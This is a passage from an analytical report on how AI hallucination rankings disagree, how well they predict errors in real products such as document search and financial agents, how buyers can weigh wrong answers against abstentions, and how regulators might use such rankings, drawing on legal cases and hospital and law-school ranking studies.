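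The company that hosts an open-weight model may also affect its score. Hosts sometimes store a model's parameters at lower precision to save money, or add their own instructions to the prompt. CodingFleet reports Vectara hallucination rates for DeepSeek V3.2 of 6.3% on OpenRouter and 5.8% on DeepInfra. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 4.1% on OpenRouter and 4.9% on Together.ai. With about 7,700 articles, chance could easily produce the DeepSeek gap. The Llama gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so hosting may matter a little, but it can't explain the large reversals.

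### Sampling error

A model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Artificial Analysis runs most reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness in their answers. Jackson and colleagues ran each model only once. To justify this, they repeated the first version of the test ten times on a sample of models and found a standard deviation below 0.005, which presumably means half a point on the published scale of −100 to 100.

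That figure covers only the variation between runs on the same questions. A different set of 3,000 questions on the same subjects could move a score further, by a point or more. On Artificial Analysis's November leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, a gap small enough that a new set of questions could reverse it.

On Vectara's board, chance can produce a difference of up to about one percentage point between two models with rates near 10%. Five of the models in CodingFleet's comparison had rates between 10.1% and 10.8%, so their order could be due to chance. Opus 4.7's rate was 2.7 points higher than GPT-5.5's, which is too large a difference for chance to explain.

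Smaller tests can reverse the order of models. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 models in Chinese for factual hallucinations, which contradict reality, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the context. o4-mini scored 96 for faithfulness and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84, whereas FACTS Grounding ranked Gemini first at 74% and o4-mini last at 29%.

The faithfulness scores for the models in eighth place and below are all multiples of 4, as they would be if the test had 25 items. In that case, o4-mini passed 24 items and Gemini passed 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On FACTS Grounding, the gap is 45 points and each score has a margin of error of 3 points or less. Differences in language and task may also contribute to the disagreement, but the Hong Kong result is too imprecise to count as evidence that o4-mini is more faithful.

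New questions can change the ranking of even a fairly large group of models. SSP-Bench compared how 20 models ranked on established tests and on newly generated questions. About 78% of model pairs kept the same order, and the average model moved 3.5 places. The top four, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, kept their places. Chance, harder questions and leaked answers to the old tests could all have contributed to the changes, but the comparison alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

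### Which disagreements are legitimate?

A disagreement between rankings is legitimate if it would remain even with unlimited questions and perfect grading. The reversal between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 probably qualifies, because search helped one far more than the other. GPT-5 leads o3 on attempted accuracy but not on accuracy, and this probably qualifies too, because the two measures score abstentions differently. GLM-5.2's results are probably another case, because declining a short question and supporting every claim in a long answer are different skills, and a 62-point improvement in one came with almost no improvement in the other.

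The low correlations within FACTS also mostly reflect real differences between its tests. Scores on each test span more than 20 points, and the margins of error are only 2 to 4 points. Judge errors could have lowered the correlations that involve Grounding and Multimodal, but Parametric and Search, which both use short answers that are easier to grade, still have a correlation of only 0.23.

The 16-fold difference in o3-mini-high's rate is harder to defend. Both boards measure whether output is faithful to a source, and if the older grader was missing many errors, harder material alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. At least one of the rates is probably a poor estimate of how often the model hallucinates, and the 0.8% rate is more doubtful. Settling the disagreement over Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 on closed-book questions would require testing both models on both sets of questions at the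 same reasoning setting.

Opus 4.7's reversal is probably partly legitimate, but its low place on Vectara's board is less certain than the margin of error suggests. If Vectara's detector catches about a quarter of hallucinated summaries, Opus and GPT-5.5 could be equally faithful and still score 12.0% and 9.3%, because the detector would only need to catch 31% of Opus's hallucinated summaries and 24% of GPT-5.5's. If it catches 27% for both, their true hallucination rates are about 45% and 35%. Human checks of 500 summaries from each model would be enough to distinguish a gap of that size from no gap.

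## Do rankings predict errors in real use, and how should a buyer read them?

Public rankings are a rough guide to errors in real use, and they sometimes put models in the wrong order. In one test of commercial products, a buyer could have predicted the worst performer from its model's score on AA-Omniscience. But on real financial requests, a model with a very high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience made false claims much less often than a model with a very low one. These comparisons can't settle how well rankings predict errors, because none of the studies in this section was designed to test a ranking and each includes only a few of the ranked models.

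### When the documents don't contain the answer

Many companies use AI to answer questions from their own documents, and they want the product to say so when the documents lack an answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, by three researchers at CustomGPT.ai, checked this for three commercial products in August 2026, including the one their company sells. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and writes its answer from what it finds.)

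The researchers loaded each product with 1,000 web documents, one for each question in SimpleQA Verified, and asked every question three times. In 18 cases the document turned out not to contain the answer, and the researchers kept those questions as a test. They counted any answer as a violation, even a correct one, because it must have come from the model's memory.

| Product | Model inside | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy | Abstained | Answered without support |
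|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 times |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 98.0% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 times |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 97.5% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 times |

Google's product was the most accurate, but it almost never reported that the documents had no answer. Of its 53 unsupported answers, 33 were right, because SimpleQA's questions are about public facts that a model may have learned in training. A model can't have learned a company's private contracts that way, so answering questions about them without support would probably produce made-up answers. The test didn't include private documents, so this is a guess.

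A buyer could have expected Google's result from AA-Omniscience, where Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%. A closed-book score for GPT-5.4, however, would have led a buyer to expect OpenAI's product to guess more often than it did. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 the same 1,000 questions without any documents, it tried to answer 84% of them and got only 34% of those right. Inside the product, it declined 78% of the time when the documents lacked the answer.

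The researchers had an obvious interest in the result, but the setup put their own product, CustomGPT.ai, at a disadvantage. They told the Google and OpenAI products to decline when the documents didn't help, and couldn't give that instruction to CustomGPT.ai. It still declined most often, though its apparent lead over OpenAI on the unanswerable questions was about one question in 18, too small a difference to mean anything.

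OpenAI's product ranked first at all four penalties the researchers tried, from 1 to 9. Google's ranked second at penalties of 1, 2 and 4, but fell behind CustomGPT.ai's at 9 because the scoring counted right answers from memory as errors. If only false answers had lost points, Google's product would have stayed ahead by about 0.03, on a scale where a perfect product scores 1. A hospital that wants answers only from its own dosing protocol should count right answers from memory as errors, but a help desk for general questions might not.

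### One model in several harnesses

A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, and it determines which tools the model can use and what material it sees. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 230 financial questions, all adapted from real requests. One question was whether AMD's guidance to investors has tended to be conservative or optimistic. Such questions have no reference answer, so a judge model first scored each response against a list of criteria written for that question.

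An AI auditor then looked for support for each claim in the response, first in the log of the agent's searches and calculations, and then in outside evidence where the log wasn't enough. A claim counted as a hallucination only if nothing in the log supported it and outside evidence contradicted it. For example, the model Kimi K3 told a user that shares in Pop Mart, a Chinese toy company, had risen 16.6% that year, although a report it had just retrieved showed an 18% fall.

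The audit changed the order at the top. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in a harness called Pi scored about 95.4 out of 100 before the audit and 87.8 after it, falling from first place to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex CLI lost only 0.3 points, finishing at 89.2, and rose from fifth to first. Their final scores are close enough that chance could explain the order, but the difference in how often they hallucinated is far too large to be due to chance.

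| Model | Harness | Responses with a hallucinated claim | Claims per response | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 0.9% | 32 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Pi | 2.6% | 49 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 3.0% | 46 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DSH | 7.4% | 47 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Pi | 10.9% | 56 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini CLI | 12.6% | 85 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Codex CLI | 13.0% | 70 | 88.8 |
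| Claude Opus 5.5 | DSH | 21.7% | 47 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DSH | 31.3% | 82 | 85.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Pi | 41.7% | 127 | 87.8 |

Financial experts mostly agreed with the audit. When they compared pairs of answers whose order the audit had reversed, they preferred the audit's order 66% of the time and the original order 20% of the time. On individual claims, the auditor's verdicts matched the experts' about 92% of the time, roughly as often as the experts' verdicts matched each other. However, hallucinations made up less than 1% of claims for most combinations, so even a few mistaken verdicts could matter. Zhou, He and colleagues rechecked every claim the auditor marked as false, which reduces this risk.

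AA-Omniscience would have misled a buyer here. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 15% on the same version of the test. But on the financial requests, Argon made false claims in 12.6% of its responses, four times as often as Sol in Codex CLI and about 14 times as often as Astra.

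The most likely reason is that the two tests require different behavior. Models can't look anything up on AA-Omniscience, whereas Sol could search in *AgenticFinBench* and typically made seven tool calls per response in Codex CLI. Argon also made nearly twice as many claims per response as Sol, which gave it more chances to be wrong, but its error rate per claim was higher too (0.23% against 0.09%). Nobody ran Argon in the same harness as Sol, so part of the gap may come from Argon's harness, Gemini CLI. The reasoning settings also differed between the tests, since the AA-Omniscience figures for Sol and Astra come from their maximum setting.

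DeepSeek V4.1 Flash hallucinated in 13% of its responses in one harness and 42% in another, a difference that no score for the model alone could have predicted. More searching doesn't seem to have prevented hallucinations. In Pi, DeepSeek used tools for nearly every request, with a median of 20 calls. Claude Opus 5.5 in Codex CLI used no tools in more than half of its responses, yet only 13.5% of them contained a hallucination.

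Harder requests also produced more errors. Across all 18 combinations, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 12% for simple lookups to 20% for full research tasks. A buyer who tests a product on simple lookups will probably underestimate how often it makes errors in an investment report. Most of the requests were in Chinese, and the researchers selected them by hand and by rule, so the exact rates may not apply to a bank in London.

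### Easy questions, asked again and again

A model can also be wrong about things it usually gets right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures this with 544 easy questions, which Google DeepMind released as a benchmark on November 24. For one question, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and under the strictest score, a model gets credit for a group only if it succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

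The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. On the strict score they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The drop is so large because every attempt must succeed. A model with a 98% chance of being right each time will get four independent attempts all right only 92% of the time. The weakest models fell much further, with gaps of up to 80 points between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time.

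In the reliability test described in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, GPT-6.2 Sol second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. A buyer looking for a low hallucination rate would have passed over the top two, which had rates of 59% and 55% on AA-Omniscience, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Accuracy would have been a better guide to the winner, since GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy.

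These results don't conflict, because a model may guess wildly about obscure facts and still count mugs correctly every time. For a company that processes thousands of routine invoices, consistency on easy tasks probably matters more than not guessing on hard ones.

The exam overstates how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong. It also relies heavily on images. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. A buyer who needs only text should give the overall ranking little weight.

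### News and public information

People also ask chatbots about benefits, elections and current events, where the right answer may have changed recently. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, spent ten weeks in 2026 asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that the charity tested five models. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance.

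Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that the chatbots answered many questions accurately and that none repeated the central falsehoods behind the most sensitive questions. But they sometimes gave old figures or policies as current. Several also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. A chatbot might, for instance, give someone in Scotland the prescription charge for England, which is accurate but doesn't apply to them. Answers sometimes changed from day to day, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer to a question it had previously handled.

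A buyer couldn't have predicted most of these failures from a closed-book ranking, because the rankings leave out the questions that cause them. SimpleQA only includes questions with a single, unchanging answer, which makes grading fair but excludes questions about policies that change and rules that depend on where the user lives. Artificial Analysis asks each question only once, so it can't detect that a model answers the same question correctly on one day and incorrectly on another.

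Two other tests from August 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how well chatbots handle false claims. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to write queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. Two days earlier, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave it misinformation about fake images and false claims online, both before and after it published fact checks on them.

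The choice of claims may explain the difference. A chatbot can find many articles about a well-known propaganda story, but perhaps one or none about a fake picture from the same week. Huo also found that the AI summaries above search results did worse than chatbots. Google offers both kinds of product, and a ranking of its models doesn't score either of them.

The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

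A buyer who had relied on Google's own tests would have expected the opposite. Gemini 2.5 Pro had led SimpleQA Verified and later came first on FACTS Grounding. The broadcasters tested free consumer assistants, which may have run a smaller model, so their results don't directly contradict Google's. But neither ranking checks whether an answer credits the right news outlet, which Gemini got wrong more often than anything else.

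### What a model's score leaves out

Adding web search can change how models rank against each other, as it did with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on HalluHard. A buyer whose product searches the web should therefore ignore rankings from tests without search unless tests with search produce the same order.

Companies also add a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the user doesn't see. If a company tells its assistant to always be helpful and never leave a customer without an answer, the model may guess much more than it does under AA-Omniscience's cautious instructions. But telling a model to decline doesn't always work, as we saw with Google's document-search product.

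A company's mix of questions can affect its error rate more than its choice of model. Suppose 5% of its questions are as hard as those on AA-Omniscience, and every leading model gets 1% of the rest wrong. A model that gets 22% of AA-Omniscience wrong would then get about 2.1% of the company's questions wrong, and one that gets 5% wrong would get about 1.2% wrong. The 17-point gap on the benchmark would shrink to less than one point on the company's questions.

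The wording of a question can also affect whether a model answers it correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four models on about 400 questions, putting each question in seven equivalent wordings and asking each wording five times. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, rewording a question changed whether the answer was right more often than repeating it did. On TruthfulQA, the small model Qwen-3 8B gave one right and one wrong answer in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. All four models are now old or small, and newer ones may be more consistent. Even so, a test made of neatly written questions may not show how well a model answers customers who type in fragments.

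Human checking removes some errors before they do harm, but some models' responses take more work to check than others. In *AgenticFinBench*, GPT-6 Astra had the fewest responses with hallucinations, yet about 15% of its claims were true but had no support in its log. A reviewer would have to find sources for roughly five claims per response. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Pi, a reviewer would have to find sources for only about two, although its responses were four times as long and much more likely to contain a falsehood.

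### Carbon or Fable?

A buyer could realistically face a choice between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1. In Artificial Analysis's November 2026 figures, Gemini answers about 59 of every 100 AA-Omniscience questions correctly and about 5 incorrectly, while Claude answers 68 correctly and 22 incorrectly.

Let a right answer be worth 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −k. Before rounding, Fable gives about 9.4 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and 17.4 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice if k is above about 0.54 (9.4 ÷ 17.4), meaning that a wrong answer does more than about 54% as much harm as a right answer does good. Below that, Fable is better. Because the published scores are rounded, the true break-even point could be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.60.

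| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Carbon, value per 100 questions | Fable, value per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58 | 64 |
| 0.54 | 56 | 56 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 2 | 49 | 24 |
| 4 | 40 | −20 |

If someone is collecting leads that they will check anyway, a wrong answer may waste only a minute, and Fable's wider knowledge is worth having. For a pharmacist's assistant, k could easily be above 4. Fable would then do more harm than good on questions this hard, while Carbon would remain useful until k reached about 13.

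Abstentions may also inconvenience users, who then have to ask someone else. Carbon leaves about 37 of every 100 questions without a right or wrong answer, compared with 10 for Fable. If each of those subtracts a fifth of the value of a right answer, the break-even point rises from 0.54 to about 0.85.

Human review can change which model a buyer should choose. Suppose a wrong answer that reaches a customer costs 2, which makes Carbon clearly better without review. If staff catch nine errors in ten, and each caught error costs 0.1 in lost time, the average cost of a wrong answer falls to 0.29 and Fable becomes the better choice. But staff must check about 90 answers from Fable for every 63 from Carbon, so Carbon is better again if checking one answer costs more than about 0.16.

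These calculations apply to hard questions that the model answers from memory. If only 5% of a company's questions are like that, and the two models do equally well on the rest, the break-even point stays at 0.54 but the gap between the models' scores is 20 times smaller. At k = 1, Carbon's advantage falls from 8 points per 100 questions to 0.4, and a difference in price or speed could easily outweigh it.

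### A procedure for buyers

1. **Pick the ranking whose task is closest to the planned use.** For an assistant that summarizes documents, Vectara's board and FACTS Grounding are more relevant than AA-Omniscience. A law firm could look at Harvey LAB-AA, a test that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey. It has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

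2. **Work out the wrong-answer share.** On AA-Omniscience, subtract the net score from the accuracy. For Fable, 68 − 46 = 22. If only the accuracy and the hallucination rate are available, multiply the hallucination rate by the share of questions that the model didn't get right. On Vectara's board, buyers should read the hallucination rate together with the answer rate.

3. **Set a penalty before looking at the candidates.** The people who deal with mistakes, such as a complaints team or a compliance officer, are the best judges of what a wrong answer costs. They should also put a cost on abstentions. Setting these figures first makes it harder to adjust them later in favor of a model that someone already prefers.

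4. **Test two or three candidates on real questions, inside the product.** The test should use the same search tools, system prompt and reasoning setting that customers will get, and keep the customers' own wording. It should include questions that the documents can't answer, and more than the 18 in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*. Asking some questions several times will show whether the answers are stable. About 100 questions are usually enough to tell a model that is wrong 5% of the time from one that is wrong 22% of the time. Telling 3% from 5% takes about 1,500 for each model. Even 300 answers without a single error are compatible with a true error rate of 1%.

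5. **Repeat the test whenever the model version changes.** By November 17, Anthropic had already replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, so the choice worked out above was out of date within weeks. A newer version isn't always better at everything. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about software, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A buyer who keeps the same private questions and the same graders can see such a drop before customers do.

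## Can regulators use rankings to hold developers to account?

A regulator could use a hallucination ranking to check a company's advertising, to set a legal minimum standard, or to put public pressure on developers that rank badly. Checking advertising is the most promising use, because authorities already act against accuracy claims that companies can't support. No current ranking is good enough to set a legal minimum standard. Publishing ranks can improve performance, but some hospitals and law schools have responded to rankings by avoiding whatever would lower their scores.

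### Checking a company's claims

The clearest case about a hallucination rate involves Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells AI that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), at least four major hospitals were sending patient data to Pieces, and investigators found the company's figures "likely inaccurate".

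Pieces agreed to disclose truthfully how accurate its products are and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. Healthcare Dive reports that the company denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and said the agreement was not a financial settlement. The case therefore ended without a finding on the true error rate.

A rate that low would be very hard to prove. To be 95% confident that it was below 1 in 100,000, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations. At five minutes per summary, clinicians would need 25,000 hours to check them. A public ranking couldn't have proved it either. Vectara's board has 7,731 articles, so even a perfect result there would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 2,600 for summaries of articles, not of patient records.

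According to HIPAA Journal, Pieces used "hallucination" for outputs that were incorrect or misleading, so its rate of "severe" hallucinations presumably left some of those out. A company that decides which errors are severe has a lot of control over the rate it reports.

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a similar case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing found 53% on general-purpose text, barely better than chance. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the tool only on academic writing but marketed it for blog posts and all other kinds of text.

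Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025) dates the FTC's final order against Workado to August 28, 2025. The order allows the company to advertise its detector's accuracy only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim, and requires it to keep that evidence and file compliance reports. Each violation of such an order can cost up to $53,088. Workado did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop.

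Workado's case is the better model for using test results as evidence, although it isn't about hallucination. Independent testers measured the product on the kind of text its customers would use, and the result was too far from the advertised figure for sampling error to explain. A public ranking could provide similar evidence if its task matched the advertised use. Neither case went to trial, so no court has decided how much weight such evidence deserves.

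xAI's claim that Grok 4.20 had "the lowest hallucination rate on the market" would be a reasonable place to try this. A regulator could ask xAI which test it relied on and what evidence it held. The AA-Omniscience results from April would then be useful, because they contradict the claim for the non-reasoning version. They would also raise a harder question, which is whether buyers understood what the rate measured.

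A ranking is less useful for checking a figure from a developer's own test, such as the rate that OpenAI revised twice after launching GPT-6 Astra. For that, a regulator would need the test items, the graded answers and the results of every run.

### When one false statement is enough

A company can also be liable for a particular false statement, however reliable its model is on average. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishers had complained about what users saw when they searched for one company's name with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested.

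One overview began with the answer that yes, the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to unrelated companies and described subscription traps. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers. The publishers complained on February 2, and a similar overview appeared on February 10.

The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court replied that a publisher remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google repeated its argument after the ruling.

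The interim injunction bars Google from repeating the false statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court assessed the statements one by one and refused to ban two of them, one because the publishers hadn't shown it was false and the other because it didn't appear in either overview. The court didn't consider any accuracy rate or ranking. A very low hallucination rate wouldn't have helped Google, because this kind of legal claim doesn't require the publisher to prove fault.

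The ruling comes from a court of first instance and isn't a final decision on the dispute. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, finds that it takes a different approach from a second German decision. But under both, a company loses the usual protection of a neutral intermediary if users would understand the AI's output as the company's own statement.

A ranking could matter more where liability depends on fault. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 case in the US state of Georgia, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT invented a legal complaint accusing the host of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI for several reasons, including unchallenged expert evidence that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors. In a similar case, either side could cite the developer's rank as evidence on that point.

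Liability for false statements penalizes a wrong answer about a company but not an abstention, so a cautious search company might stop answering questions about scams, even when its answers would be right and useful. Google doesn't seem to have done that here, since later overviews still answered the question and warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

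The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy. Article 15 doesn't set a minimum score or name any ranking.

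The rule applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover every chatbot. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists the areas where stand-alone systems can count as high-risk, including employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and the administration of justice. AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices can also be high-risk.

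A company that built a tool on Gemini to screen job applicants would have to declare the tool's accuracy, and Gemini's score on AA-Omniscience would be a poor substitute for measuring it. The tool's error rate would depend on its prompt, its documents and, as *AgenticFinBench* showed, the software around the model.

Developers of general-purpose models may still be affected. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, requires a model's supplier and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The screening company could use that agreement to ask Google for detailed error rates, but the Act doesn't entitle it to any particular ranking or metric.

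Article 15 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on July 27 postponed it. According to White & Case, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, the separate chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, but that chapter doesn't include the accuracy rule.

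The Munich court briefly considered the AI Act but did not rely on it. It reasoned that the parts already in force would only let the publishers complain to a supervisory authority and would not replace their rights under German law.

The delay leaves time to decide what accuracy should mean for systems that write free text. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect Article 15's legal terms with machine-learning research, partly to inform future benchmarks. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* reproduces the Act's guidance that providers should communicate performance metrics without "misunderstandings or misleading statements". A manual that declared a "hallucination rate" without defining it would not meet that guidance.

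### What a pass mark would reward

A legal minimum based on a ranking would reward the same behavior as the ranking's scoring rule, but with much more at stake. The table applies three invented pass marks to November 2026 results from AA-Omniscience v1.1.

| Pass mark | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 | Model that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate of 20% or less | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
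| 10% or less of all questions wrong | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 10% or less wrong and at least 50% right | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Under the first two rules, a regulator would approve a model that never answers and reject the one with the most right answers. Adding a minimum number of right answers would exclude the model that never answers, but it would also narrowly exclude Argon, which gets only about 2% of the questions wrong. A pharmacist might well prefer Argon to any model that passes only because it gets enough answers right, so one pass mark can't suit every use.

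Changing a test's questions could also change a model's legal status. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% in September and 4% after the October revision. Under a 10% limit, the same model would have gone from illegal to legal within a month. A regulator would have to either keep using one version of the test, which would give developers time to tune their models to it, or adjust the limit with every revision.

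Developers could also keep trying until they passed. If the limit were 10% wrong answers on 3,000 questions, a model with a true rate of 11% would pass by luck about 4% of the time. If the developer submitted ten equally reliable versions, each tested on fresh questions, at least one would pass about a third of the time. An official test would therefore need to limit the number of attempts or count all of them.

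### Lessons from hospitals

Publishing results can change behavior even without a pass mark. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for hospitals and surgeons that performed coronary bypass operations. These report cards are the best-studied example of public ranking, and they show how a provider can improve its score by avoiding difficult cases.

Suppose a surgeon has 80 low-risk patients, each with a 1% chance of dying, and 20 high-risk patients, each with a 10% chance. The expected death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away half of the high-risk patients, the rate falls to 2.0%, even though the surgery is no better. The states adjusted their figures for how sick patients were, but surgeons could see signs of risk that were not in the records.

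In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and colleagues looked for this effect in Medicare records of elderly heart patients. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They also followed all heart attack patients, including those who had no operation, so that the results would include any harm to patients who were turned away. After the report cards appeared, bypass operations shifted toward healthier patients. Costs rose, and sicker patients had worse outcomes.

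Some findings favor the report cards. Dranove and colleagues also found that sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better. Edward Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that New York's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Part of that fall may come from record-keeping. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld (1995) found that hospitals had started recording risk factors such as chronic lung disease much more often, which makes patients look sicker and a surgeon's adjusted results look better.

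Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) avoided that problem by using unadjusted death rates for elderly bypass patients. Between 1987 and 1992, the rate fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally, which left New York's rate about 17% lower than if it had followed the national trend. They also found no sign that more patients were leaving the state for surgery. These results do not rule out harm to some of the sickest patients, but they make it hard to dismiss the report cards as a failure.

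Report cards may work partly through professional pride. Jonathan Kolstad (2013) found that Pennsylvania surgeons improved much more from learning how they compared with their peers than from the financial incentive. AI researchers may care about their standing too, but a developer can test its own models, so it has less to learn from a public score.

A model that abstains on hard questions resembles a surgeon who turns away high-risk patients. The comparison fits Vectara's ranking especially well, because the hallucination rate excludes articles the model skips, just as a surgeon's death rate excludes patients the surgeon doesn't treat. But abstaining can be the best response when the model would get the answer wrong, and the user can often look elsewhere within seconds, while a heart patient has far fewer options.

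AI models are also easier to compare fairly than surgeons, because every model can get the same questions, whereas surgeons treat different patients. The publisher therefore doesn't have to adjust for difficulty. A tester can also repeat a question and forbid abstention. But AI rankings are more vulnerable in one way, because a developer can train a model on leaked or imitated test questions, while a surgeon can't practice in advance on the patients who will count toward the ranking.

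### Lessons from law schools

*Rankings and Reactivity*, by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder (2007), uses interviews with deans, professors and other staff to study how American law schools responded to the annual *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high admission-test scores, because those scores counted toward the ranking. Some placed students with lower scores in part-time programs, which the ranking didn't count at the time. Some hired their own graduates temporarily to raise their employment rates.

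Many interviewees thought the ranking measured law schools poorly, but they responded to it because applicants and employers did. Developers could face similar pressure from customers, though the law school evidence can't show whether developers train their models in response to it.

As with the part-time programs, an AI developer could put its effort into the reasoning setting that a ranking tests and neglect the others. Ranking every setting on sale would make this harder.

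Espeland and Sauder also describe how a ranking can become self-fulfilling. *U.S. News* asked academics and lawyers to rate schools' reputations, and people who knew little about a school could base their rating on its earlier rank. This is less of a danger for AA-Omniscience or FACTS, because a model's previous rank doesn't affect whether its next answer is right.

### What an official ranking would need

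A ranking for official use should meet at least six conditions. The table applies them to the three main company-run rankings.

| Condition | AA-Omniscience | Vectara | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent operator | Partly: sells services to companies it ranks | Partly: sells the grader | No: Google ranks its own models |
| Private questions open to audit | Partly: publishes a sample | No | Partly: publishes about half |
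| Wrong answers and abstentions reported together | Yes, after some arithmetic | Yes | Only on the closed-book test |
| Named model versions and settings | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Error margins | Partly: covers repeat runs only | No | Yes |
| Record of changes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

AA-Omniscience comes closest to being a ranking regulators could use, but an official body would still need to inspect its private questions. The body could have outside experts confidentially check a random sample of the reference answers and the judge model's grades, to find mistakes without revealing the questions to developers.

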